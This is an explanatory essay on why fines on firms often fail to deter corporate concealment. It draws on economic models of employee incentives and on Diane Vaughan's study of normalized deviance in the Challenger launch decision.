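# Organizational pressure and normalized deviance as limits on deterring corporate concealment

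## Why it matters who decides to conceal

Corporate concealment means keeping a fact from a regulator, board or customer who is entitled to know it. A company can do this by lying or by leaving something out, but it can also happen because nobody passes the fact on. Governments usually respond with penalties meant to deter concealment by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. This approach assumes a lot about how concealment happens inside a company.

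Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. Some of its pumps have a battery that can die without warning. The law requires the company to report this defect, but the company doesn't. Two years later the regulator finds out and fines the company $50 million. Whose decision did the regulator hope to change?

Suppose a company is fined $50 million for concealing test results that showed its batteries failing. The chief executive may have concealed them after considering the price of a recall. A manager three levels down may have withheld them because the launch had already slipped twice. Or the test engineers may have seen so many batteries fail in the lab, with no harm to anyone, that they no longer thought of it as a defect. The fine is the same in all three cases. It at least bears on what the chief executive was weighing, but its effect on the manager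 is much less clear, and the engineers would be baffled to hear that it had anything to do with them.

A fine like this is a firm-level penalty, meaning a fine, settlement or restriction imposed on the company rather than a named person. The same puzzle arises at an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), where a worrying test result may pass through a researcher, a team lead and an executive before anyone outside the company sees it.

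### The rule behind the fine

The modern form of deterrence theory comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974 reprint), assumed that a person commits an offense if the expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. For a company, with everything counted in money, this comes down to one line. Write G for the gain from concealing, p for the probability of detection and F for the penalty on detection. The company complies when

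G < p × F

If hiding the defect is worth $20 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the company, because at exactly $200 million the expected penalty equals the gain. The $50 million fine on the pump maker had an expected cost of $5 million beforehand, a quarter of what concealment was worth. The regulator could also raise the chance of detection to 20%, which would lower the break-even fine to $100 million. Either change has the same effect on an offender who cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a proportional rise in the penalty, while offenders who like risk respond more to the same proportional rise in the chance of conviction.

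There are good reasons to think actual penalties fall short of the break-even point. Misconduct can stay hidden for years and fines are often small, so breaking the law can pay shareholders even after allowing for the consequences, as ProMarket points out. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) lists several causes: authorities hold fines down for fear of hurting innocent stakeholders, politicians protect important companies, well-resourced companies are expensive to pursue, and limited liability and bankruptcy cap what a company can lose. If the pump maker is worth $150 million, no fine can cost its owners more than that. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is at most $15 million, so concealment would still pay even if a regulator announced a billion-dollar fine. Georgetown Law (2026) similarly argues that technology companies have reason to treat enforcement as a manageable cost of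 doing business.

Most of these complaints are about the numbers used in the rule rather than the rule itself. But Becker's offender is a person who both enjoys the gain and suffers the punishment. When a company conceals something, the company receives the gain and pays the fine, while the employee who leaves the battery out of the report may see little of either. That employee can face internal sanctions, which are penalties a company imposes on its own people, such as dismissal, lost pay or lost promotion. The employee can also face individual liability, meaning legal penalties on a named employee or executive. How much of a firm-level penalty reaches the employee through these channels is a question for economic models of employees inside firms.

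*Battle for our Souls* (2022) notes that many jurisdictions hold companies criminally liable only for crimes by the board or senior management, or only when they lack effective compliance. In those jurisdictions, the company might face no criminal penalty for the manager's decision to withhold the test results.

Becker's rule does not require anyone at the pump maker to have multiplied a probability by a fine, so the common objection that people do not make such calculations is weaker than it looks. Becker himself rejected perfect knowledge and "lightning-fast calculation" as caricatures of economic theory. The rule can work well enough if people grow more cautious as the penalty grows, but somebody has to notice that the act might attract a penalty.

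### From types of firm to people inside the firm

In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of firm that break rules. The amoral calculator breaks the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The political citizen breaks a rule because its managers think the rule is unreasonable. The incompetent organization would comply if it could, but its people misunderstand the rule or fail to get the rest of the company to follow it.

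Under these three pictures, an inspector should punish the calculator, negotiate with the political citizen, and teach the incompetent organization. Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement built on one picture backfires when the violation has another cause. If the battery report went missing because two departments each thought the other had filed it, a $200 million fine is a needlessly expensive way to correct the error.

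Their typology classifies whole firms, which makes it awkward to apply to concealment. A company that thinks a reporting rule is foolish can object in public, but hiding the defect is a further step that someone has to take. Calculation and incompetence can also occur in different parts of the same company, so it helps to ask about the people involved.

For a long time, there was surprisingly little evidence about whether organizations weigh costs and benefits before engaging in misconduct. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), complained that scholars often invoked the amoral calculator but seldom tested it. In one of the few tests she could find, Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies have no shareholders to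 enrich, so this result is weak evidence about companies. Still, it is a reason to demonstrate calculation in each case rather than assume it.

### Three accounts of concealment

The simplest account is that executives choose to conceal. They know the fact, know that somebody is entitled to it, and decide that silence is more advantageous than disclosure. This account treats executives as amoral calculators, and Becker's rule applies to it most directly, at least where their own fortunes depend on the company's. Such choices clearly happen. In Gilbert Geis's study of price fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, which Vaughan discusses, executives admitted that they had known the scheme was illegal.

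The incentive account places the decision to conceal below the executives. Executives set a launch date, a sales target or a budget, and employees who find that they can't meet it honestly hide the shortfall. Pressure to meet targets for output, cost or schedule is called production pressure. Much of it passes through middle managers, who receive targets from executives and are responsible for the people who do the work. According to Vaughan, researchers have repeatedly found that goals set at the top in response to competition become pressure to break rules in the middle and lower ranks. Staff cuts have the same effect if the targets stay the same. On this account, people do calculate, but they consider their own bonus, promotion and job, so a poor review next month can easily outweigh a fine that the company might pay in five years.

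Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept a departure from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. On this account, the people involved no longer see a violation. Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Normalization often occurs with structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for information lost to overseers through hierarchy, specialization and distance, without anyone hiding it on purpose. A company can therefore conceal a fact without anyone deciding to conceal it. For example, an engineer might include a warning in a forty-page report on batteries, and a colleague might leave it out when summarizing the report on one slide. Division of labor can even produce a violation from steps that were each legitimate.

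How strictly to take "no longer see a violation" is open to dispute. Vaughan suggests that normalization may also have occurred among Geis's price fixers, since they were following the norms of their industry and did not think of themselves as deviant. That stretches the idea a long way, because people who know that an act is illegal can already weigh the expected punishment against the gain, as in Becker's model, and a large enough fine might prompt them to do so. Only the stricter reading, on which the people involved believe they are complying, distinguishes the normalization account from the other two.

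The accounts lead an investigator to expect different things.

| | Executive choice | Incentives | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Senior files hold the bad result, perhaps with a costing or legal advice; reports to outsiders omit it | Senior files hold targets and deadlines; the softened or missing reports sit lower down | Routine, signed paperwork records the problem openly and calls it acceptable |
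| Timing | Starts when disclosure becomes expensive, for example just before a launch | Clusters around deadlines and follows tougher targets or staff cuts | Builds up over years in small steps, with no date on which anyone decided |
| Who knew | A few senior people, early on | Employees and middle managers; knowledge thins out toward the top | Many people knew the fact; hardly anyone thought it a violation |
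| Response to a larger fine | Less concealment once the expected penalty passes the gain | Little change unless executives alter targets or internal sanctions | No change until someone comes to see the practice as a violation |

It is easy to read too much into documents. Someone who carefully calculates the gains from wrongdoing writes nothing down, so a lack of incriminating documents proves little. Incriminating documents can also mislead, because they can show that someone made a calculation without showing that they thought it was wrong. The best-known example is a Ford memo, which surfaced in the investigation of the Pinto, that set the cost of a safer design against expected deaths priced at $200,000 each. The memo looks like amoral calculation, but Frank Cullen, who wrote the standard study of the case, told Vaughan that the people at Ford may have regarded it as simply good business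 by the norms of their company and industry.

Evidence about who knew has a different weakness, because executives can practice willful blindness, deliberately avoiding knowledge that would make them responsible. An executive who sets an impossible deadline and makes it plain that bad news is unwelcome will have no more incriminating emails than one who really didn't know. The first has in effect chosen concealment and left the details to others. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look for questions that an executive in that position would normally ask but didn't, or for warnings that reached people close to the executive and were never passed on.

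The response to a larger fine is closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is more complicated than the table suggests, even when executives choose to conceal, which is supposed to be the easy case. If concealment gains a company $20 million and has a 10% chance of being detected, a fine of $210 million should deter it, because the expected penalty is $21 million. But if the company spends $2 million on hiding the defect better and cuts the chance of detection to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $10.5 million against a net gain of $18 million, and concealment is profitable again. The fine would then have to exceed $360 million to deter it. So even an executive who weighs gains and penalties perfectly may respond to a higher fine by concealing more skillfully.

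Under the incentive account, a fine can do harm. Vaughan observes that fines add to the competitive pressure on an organization. If executives try to earn the money back by tightening targets, the middle manager who hid a bad result to meet a deadline now has more deadlines to meet. Under the normalization account, the threat of a fine does not deter people, because they believe they are complying and expect no penalty of any size. A fine might still have an effect after it is imposed. News that a competitor has paid heavily for the same practice could lead the engineers to look at their batteries again, though a clear letter from the regulator might do the same at lower cost.

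Penalizing individuals rather than the company addresses some causes of concealment. Georgetown Law wants enforcers to act against both the individuals who profit from illegal behavior and the design of the products. Individual liability makes an executive who chose concealment pay personally, instead of leaving the company to pay. It does less about concealment that results from company targets and habits. Vaughan objects that whoever replaces a punished employee inherits the same pressures, so the misconduct is likely to recur unless the setting changes too.

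None of the accounts has replaced the others. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe continuing work on both rational choice and deterrence and the strains that push companies and their employees to break the law. They describe normalization as an interest shared by criminologists and scholars of regulation. Vaughan criticizes the idea of the amoral calculator but accepts that organizations do produce amoral calculation.

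All three accounts can also apply to the same defect at different times. At the pump maker, the engineers might get used to batteries failing over three years of testing. A new hire then reports the problem as a defect, and a middle manager with a launch in six weeks asks for milder wording. A year after the launch, a hospital complains, the regulator sends a letter, and the chief executive, now fully informed, signs a reply denying any knowledge of battery failures. The threat of a fine might have stopped the chief executive from signing, but it would probably have had little effect on the manager and none on the engineers.

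## How a penalty on the firm reaches an employee: economic models

The pump maker gains $20 million by hiding its battery defect and faces a 10% chance of detection, so a fine above $200 million should deter it. That calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose a middle manager makes the decision instead. She can meet her launch date only if the bad test results stay out of the report, and meeting it is worth $200,000 to her in bonus and promotion. If the concealment is detected, the company will dismiss her, which would cost her $600,000. At a 10% chance of detection, her expected loss is $60,000, which is less than the $200,000 she gains, so she hides the results.

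The fine isn't part of her calculation, so a regulator could raise it from $200 million to $2 billion and she would still be comparing $200,000 with $60,000. The fine affects her only if somebody above her responds to it by changing what the target is worth, what dismissal costs her, or how likely she is to get caught.

### Why the manager's odds differ from the company's

The law professor John Coffee described this mismatch in *No Soul to Damn* (1981), long before most of the formal models. He imagined a crime with a 40% risk that the authorities would catch the company, which is presumably too high for the company to accept. But if obeying the law gave a middle manager a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target, he might still think the crime was safer.

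Threatening the manager with prosecution doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another of Coffee's examples, a division manager can secure a foreign arms sale only by bribing an official. He regards a conviction as three times as bad as dismissal, but he puts the chance of conviction at 25% and the chance of dismissal if he loses the sale at 75%. The two expected losses are equal because the employer's milder sanction is three times as likely to be applied.

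Coffee blamed this partly on how large companies divide up work. Headquarters sets a profit goal for each division and leaves the methods to the division's manager. Executives can therefore insist on a 15% increase in profit without hearing how anyone achieved it, and Coffee suspected that many preferred it that way. He also thought loyalty to a small group mattered. Engineers devoted to a project may suppress bad safety findings to save it, and a plant manager may falsify environmental data because accurate data could lead to the plant's closure. So the $200,000 in the pump example needn't all be money.

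One of Coffee's cases involved concealment from a regulator. Engineers at Ford falsified emissions data for the Environmental Protection Agency by tinkering with the cars undergoing its certification tests, and Ford paid $7 million in penalties. Coffee thought it unrealistic that senior management had approved, because nobody could rig such tests for long without detection. His inference assumes that the executives would have judged this risk sensibly. He concluded that most corporate crime happens in lower and middle management, citing a *Fortune* survey that seldom found chief executives personally involved. But the survey would have produced the same result if chief executives had deliberately avoided learning about the crimes.

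### The limit on what a company can take from an employee

With a 10% chance of detection, dismissal would have to cost the manager more than $2 million to outweigh the $200,000, and few employees have that much to lose. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) analyzed cases where an employee can cause harm that exceeds any penalty the employer can impose.

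In their example, a careless employee has a 4% chance of causing a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The company pays for every accident, but it can't observe how careful the employee is, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages. To attract a careful employee who needs to expect $30,000 after the cost of taking care, the company has to offer $32,323, paid only if no accident occurs. An employee who skips the precautions can then expect $31,030, compared with $30,000 for one who takes them. So the employee skips them, even though the company is liable for the whole harm and would be willing to pay for the precautions.

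If the employee also faces a $100,000 fine, care becomes the better choice for them. With wages adjusted for the new risk, carelessness is worth $28,000 and care is still worth $30,000. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state can often collect more than an employer can, partly because it can threaten to jail people who don't pay. The company also benefits from the employee's liability, because it saves more from fewer accidents than it pays in higher wages.

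In this model, raising the company's liability above the harm does not make the employee take more care, because the company is already using the largest internal sanction it has. This result assumes that the company has no other way to influence the employee. A company that can pay for monitoring or change its targets might still respond to a larger fine. The model is about careless accidents, but the limit on internal sanctions applies equally to a manager who hides something on purpose.

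An employer can give an employee more to lose by paying above the market rate. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, gives the example of a nuclear plant operator whose market wage is $50,000. The company may find it worth paying $70,000 if the operator's extra care saves more than $20,000 in expected liability. A wage of $120,000 might be better for society, because the extra pay only moves money from the company to the operator, but the company counts all the extra pay as a cost and so settles on a lower wage.

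Shavell's model also contains a range in which a larger penalty on the company has no effect on the employee. While liability is low, the company responds to each increase by widening the gap between what the employee earns with and without an accident, and the employee takes more care. Once pay after an accident reaches zero, the company can get more care only by paying the employee above the market rate, which at first costs more than it saves. The company therefore leaves wages alone, and care stays flat until liability passes a higher threshold and then rises again. A regulator who doubled a fine within the flat range would see no change and might conclude that fines don't work.

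Shavell didn't recommend setting penalties to get past this range. The state would need to know a great deal about employees and customers to choose the right figure, and penalties greater than the harm would lead other employees to take excessive precautions.

To deter the manager with higher pay, the pump maker would have to make the job worth another $1.4 million to her, which is little compared with a $200 million fine. But the company doesn't know which manager will face the temptation, so it has to pay the premium to everyone in the same position who behaves well, as Arlen and Kraakman point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). With 20 such managers, the bill is $28 million. Arlen and Kraakman also note that high pay doesn't deter people who expect to lose their jobs if they stay honest. If missing the launch date would get the manager dismissed, a better-paid job gives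 her a stronger reason to conceal.

### What it costs to catch her

The company can instead try to catch her more often. She stops concealing once the chance of detection exceeds one third, because a third of $600,000 is $200,000. Suppose that monitoring this thorough, with independent retesting and audits of safety reports, costs $30 million. The company would also give up the $20 million it gains from concealment, but it would avoid a 10% chance of paying the fine. It therefore buys the monitoring only if 10% of the fine exceeds $50 million, so the fine has to exceed $500 million.

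| Fine | Expected fine at 10% | Result if she conceals | Result with monitoring | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $15 million | $5 million gain | $30 million loss | Profits from the concealment |
| $300 million | $30 million | $10 million loss | $30 million loss | Loses money, but still doesn't monitor |
| $600 million | $60 million | $40 million loss | $30 million loss | Buys the monitoring |

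If the fine is between $200 million and $500 million, the company would be better off with an honest manager, but making her honest costs more than it saves. This range would be narrower if monitoring cost less. If it cost $5 million instead of $30 million, a fine above $250 million would be enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Coffee used the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the necessary fine exceeds what the company can pay.

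The calculation assumes that monitoring stops concealment completely and that the regulator learns nothing from the monitoring. Relaxing those assumptions can make the problem much worse. Arlen (1994) made this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* and later developed it with Kraakman. Monitoring discourages some employees from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence about those who break it anyway, and the government may use that evidence against the company.

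Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company where, without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the violations, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. No fine is large enough to make this company monitor, because a larger fine raises the expected penalty more with monitoring than without it.

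The company's choice depends on the numbers. If monitoring left only two offenders and raised the chance of detection to one in three, the company would expect to pay two thirds of a fine, and a large enough fine would persuade it to monitor after all. The choice also depends on how easily the government can obtain what the company finds. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own documents and taped phone calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing. They favor lower penalties for companies that monitor and report, which would remove much of the reason not to monitor. Hamdani and Klement similarly find that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring.

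Employees also have to believe the monitoring is real. A broker whose employer records phone calls can't easily tell whether anyone listens to them. Once the threat of monitoring has made the brokers behave, the employer can save money by not listening. If the brokers expect this, the threat no longer deters them, even if the employer originally intended to listen.

The manager may have left the company before anyone finds out. If there is an even chance that she will still work there, detection costs her $300,000 on average, and the company has to detect two thirds of concealment to deter her. If the chance is below one third, even certain detection won't deter her. Short tenure weakens the threat from a regulator who arrives five years later more than the threat from an internal audit next month.

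Executives who decide whether to buy the monitoring may also expect to leave. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the cost of policing their employees but don't directly bear the company's liability. Suppose the pump maker's executives weigh the full $20 million gain and $30 million cost but only a fifth of the expected fine. They would then buy the monitoring only if the fine exceeded $2.5 billion. Executives who practice willful blindness might reject monitoring even if it were free.

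### Rewarding what the company can count

The company could instead make the target less valuable to the manager. With a 10% chance of detection, she would report honestly if meeting the launch date were worth less than $60,000 to her. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) helps explain why large rewards for a measurable target cause trouble. In it, Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an employee who has to divide effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

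In the simplest case, an hour of work takes the employee the same effort whichever task she spends it on. Suppose the pump maker pays for progress toward the launch but can't measure how hard anyone looks for defects. The manager earns more, without extra effort, for every hour she moves from defects to the launch, so she stops looking for defects. Paying more for the launch doesn't make her work harder on both tasks. In this model, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well and employees respond strongly to rewards.

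Holmstrom and Milgrom used the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an example. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mentioned a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Their model explains neglect, not deception, so it doesn't cover her case. But a manager who has neglected the batteries for months and has a launch in six weeks also has a reason to hide the results.

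Their model suggests that a company should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The pump maker could pay one manager a bonus for launching on time and pay someone else a fixed salary to write the safety report. This would help less if the launch manager had a say in that person's promotion. The approach also assumes that the employer wants the neglected task done. If executives would rather not hear about battery failures, a reward that draws employees' attention away from those failures serves the executives' interests.

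### When she thinks she is complying

Until now the manager has known that leaving out the test results was a violation. Suppose instead that her team has seen hundreds of batteries fail harmlessly and that normalization of deviance has set in. She thinks there is only a 5% chance that the omission would count as a violation. She is deterred only if

chance of detection × chance it counts as a violation × $600,000 > $200,000

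Even if detection is certain, she expects to lose 5% of $600,000, or $30,000, so no level of monitoring deters her. If the company understands this, it won't buy the monitoring as a deterrent, however large the fine.

This result depends on the limit on internal sanctions as well as on her belief. If she could lose more than $4 million, certain detection would deter her even if she put the chance at 5%, but not if she put it at zero. Weakening the target doesn't help much, because at 10% detection she would be deterred only if meeting the launch date were worth less than $3,000 to her, which would leave almost no incentive to meet it. She may also leave out the failures without any reward if she considers them unimportant.

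The example holds her belief fixed, which makes monitoring look less useful than it is. An auditor who finds the omission and explains that it breaks the law could raise her belief from 5% to 50%. A two-thirds chance of detection would then be enough to keep her honest. In that case, monitoring works mainly by teaching her that the omission is illegal. But the auditor has to recognize the violation, and one who has spent years with the same team may have stopped noticing the failures too.

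Her belief may also depend on the target. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, which summarizes the argument of *Battle for our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) object to the assumption that people carefully weigh costs and benefits. They cite psychological studies in which people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and unconsciously convince themselves that the option that benefits them is also ethical. Companies can make this easier through time pressure and appeals to team loyalty. If that is right, the $200,000 both outweighs the manager's fear of dismissal and helps convince her that she has nothing to fear, so a smaller reward might make her take the violation more seriously. Arlen and Kornhauser still want companies to be liable for their employees' misconduct, because companies control the training, deadlines and promotions that shape these judgments.

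### The economists' reply

In Coffee's fair summary, economists of the Chicago School, including the legal scholar Richard Posner, argued that a company will find its own way to control its employees if the penalty on it is large enough. The company already supervises them, and it can dismiss someone on suspicion without a trial.

Instead of spending $30 million on monitoring, the pump maker could cut the value of the launch target below $60,000. Suppose this slows a few projects and costs the company $5 million. The company would do it once the fine exceeded $250 million, half the fine needed to make it choose the monitoring. It could also link pay to long-run profits, so that the manager shares in any fine. Arlen and Kraakman think that making a company pay whenever its employees break the law is usually a better way to encourage such changes than having a court judge its pay plans. A plan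 that rewards good performance is likely to reward profitable misconduct as well, and the company is in a better position than a court to tell the difference.

On this view, concealment by middle managers isn't evidence against deterrence, because it may mean that fines are too small to make redesigning the company worthwhile, or that executives ignore fines that ought to be large enough. For a long time the fines were small. In the electrical equipment price-fixing case, the average corporate fine was $16,550. The largest, paid by General Electric, was $437,500, too little to give the company much reason to rebuild its management system.

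There is some sign that companies respond to penalties. After the paper company Mead pleaded no contest to price-fixing charges in 1976, the shock led it to reconsider how it motivated middle managers, according to press reports that Coffee cites. That is only one company, and a new incentive plan doesn't prove that fewer people broke the law. Coffee doubted that judges would impose large enough fines in most cases, because fines would also hurt innocent workers and shareholders. Without such fines, he thought, a company might see a convicted manager as an unlucky casualty and change nothing. Buell (2017) is also skeptical, arguing in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on how managers behave.

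A company may fail to respond to fines because they are too small or because its executives ignore them. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing companies that face similar fines but whose executives have different amounts at stake. If the fines are too small, companies should start changing their targets, pay or monitoring once the expected fine exceeds the cost of doing so, even when their executives own little stock and plan to leave soon. If executives are ignoring the fines, those companies will change little, while companies whose executives own a lot of stock or expect to stay will respond to the same fine. Arlen and Kraakman cite research by Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen that found more crime at publicly held companies where management owned a smaller share. This suggests executives' stakes matter, although these companies may differ in other ways, such as size.

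If a company actually weakened its targets and improved its monitoring but still found the same concealment, that would count against both explanations. Its employees might not recognize the concealment as a violation. An investigator could check by showing them past reports that omitted bad results and asking, with a promise of no punishment, which omissions are illegal.

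## The Challenger study and the idea of normalized deviance

The best-documented case of people ceasing to see a problem in front of them comes from NASA, a government agency. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had known for years that gas was eroding the O-rings. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold.

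The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found what looked like a clear case of amoral calculation. Congress had underfunded the shuttle program, which relied on income from launching commercial satellites, so delays cost money. NASA's managers seemed to have disregarded the engineers' warning because they wanted to keep to the schedule, and to have broken the agency's rules by not telling their superiors about the warning. If so, the managers knew they were doing wrong, and the threat of a heavy enough punishment might have stopped them.

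### How Vaughan dropped her first explanation

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she believed the commission at first. She wanted a case of misconduct by an organization that wasn't a business, to compare with corporate crime and police misconduct, and she expected Challenger to fill one chapter. To check that it qualified, she picked the three most controversial rule violations on the commission's list and compared each with NASA's written procedures. In the 13th month, she discovered that NASA had followed its rules in all three cases. She abandoned her hypothesis, and the chapter grew into a 500-page book, which she published in 1996.

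The commission had misunderstood NASA's terms. After extensive O-ring damage in 1985, for example, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. This angered commission members, who thought a constraint was a ban on flying and a waiver was a decision to ignore it. At NASA, a constraint meant that a problem needed an extra review before launch. A waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done the review and found grounds for an exception.

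Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. The commission had looked only at the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She also found a 1981 NASA document that explained them. Because the shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after engineers had done all they could, and before each flight they had to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

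Vaughan blames haste and hindsight for the commission's errors. The commission had only three months, its members searched the archive by keyword, and its staff chose witnesses who could explain a bad decision. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the commission heard only from the seven who had opposed launching.

Vaughan started again and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to the launch. She described the archive as more than 200,000 documents in her 1998 paper and as more than 122,000 pages in 2004. Either count is far more than researchers usually get in a case of suspected misconduct. The archive included about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, mostly with people who never testified to the commission. She did not interview the five key NASA managers herself until 1992. She told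 Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she feared hindsight would distort what people said after such a public disaster.

Most studies of corporate wrongdoing depend on what people say once they are in trouble. The charts and memos in this archive were written before the accident, so they are better evidence of what people thought at the time. They are still imperfect evidence, because NASA required engineers to declare the remaining risks acceptable before a flight, and an engineer with private doubts might have signed the same paperwork as one with none.

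### How damage became acceptable

NASA had not designed the O-rings to erode, so the first damage was a departure from what engineers expected. Vaughan found that the same sequence then repeated from launch to launch:

1. After a flight, engineers inspect the boosters, find damage and report it as a possible danger.
2. They analyze it, identify a cause, and either fix it or calculate how much damage the joint can tolerate.
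3. Engineers and managers together declare the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flies again.
4. The shuttle returns safely, and the damage they accepted becomes the baseline for judging the next damage.

Engineers can then accept somewhat worse damage as only a small step beyond the baseline. Vaughan rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because nobody in this sequence ignores the problem or skips the analysis. Feynman's criticism of step 4 is harder to answer. NASA claimed a safety margin of three. Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The engineers were treating a failure the shuttle had survived as evidence of safety, an error that psychologists have since studied in laboratory experiments on near misses.

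*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on the main O-rings after 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten, which leaves only five of the first 14. These figures are hard to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that most launches had no booster anomalies, which fits the early years but not the last ten flights. They fit better with her account of how the warnings changed. At first the signals were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones. Later, damage was so common that it seemed routine.

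Vaughan thinks three conditions kept the sequence going for so long. One was what the work group, the engineers and managers directly responsible for the boosters, had come to believe about the boosters. They expected problems because the design was new and every reusable shuttle came back needing repairs. No ground test could reproduce all the forces of a real flight, so they learned from the flights themselves. The damage also seemed to have a different local cause each time, so each fix looked like a success.

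Vaughan calls another condition the culture of production. Engineers learn in training that they have to trade off cost, schedule and safety, and those at NASA regarded such compromises as ordinary good practice. Production pressure there rarely took the form of an order to cut corners. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank in the sea, whereas eroding O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

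This pressure had limits. NASA postponed Challenger's last flight three times, and the same booster engineers who opposed the launch had once caused a two-month delay. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that NASA always stopped flying to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. NASA put the schedule first only when the evidence of danger was ambiguous. This suggests that managers did care about safety, but it also means that much depended on who decided which evidence was ambiguous.

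The remaining condition was structural secrecy. Before every launch, the work group's findings went through a four-level review that NASA had set up to find flaws. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the doubts. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and looked mainly at what NASA's engineers had already defined as serious. Senior officials therefore learned of the erosion along with the work group's conclusion that it was safe to fly, and they had no independent way to check that conclusion.

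### The night before the launch

When the forecast turned unusually cold, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference to decide whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

All three conditions affected the discussion. Expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so the Thiokol engineers set themselves a tight deadline. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them as a set. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument, and they attacked it more harshly than usual. Some people with relevant knowledge kept quiet because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently. The one engineer who feared the worst said nothing, in keeping with NASA's norms about who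 could speak during an engineering decision.

Thiokol's people then went off the line to talk among themselves. Four managers overruled their engineers, and Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch. There was no video link, so nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people there had been expecting NASA to call off the launch.

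The engineers had the data to convince NASA, though many of them said afterwards that they hadn't. After the accident, two commission investigators, neither of them an engineer, charted temperature against booster damage for every launch, and the link with cold was unmistakable. Vaughan thinks that this chart would have stopped the launch if someone had drawn it beforehand.

The missing chart is the best evidence that the failure wasn't entirely deliberate. The engineers who opposed the launch had a strong reason to produce the chart, since it would have won them the argument. A penalty for hiding information could not have made them produce it, because they didn't know they had the information it required. This reasoning doesn't apply to the decision to overrule them, because the four managers had heard the objections.

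### Did the managers choose the risk?

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues that managers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the danger and chose to accept it. He objects to Vaughan calling the launch a mistake because the word suggests a slip, like pressing the wrong button. NASA had selected Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last for engineering among four proposals, and it later cut safety staff and testing. The night before the launch, managers expected the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have fallen on those who wanted to launch. Allinson also argues that if culture had determined everyone's behavior in advance, nobody would be responsible for anything.

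Allinson also rejects the defense that the managers followed the rules. NASA's procedures didn't require middle managers to report the dispute to their superiors, but senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about it. He thinks any decent manager would have told them anyway.

Vaughan would probably answer that knowing about a risk is different from knowing that you are doing wrong. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official category as the boosters, and NASA flew with all of them. She could also dispute some of Allinson's facts. He says that nearly 20 engineers voted unanimously against the launch, whereas she counts 15 working engineers in the discussion and says that some of them favored launching. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. Vaughan also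 writes that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for the harm they cause, so she does not treat an explanation as an excuse.

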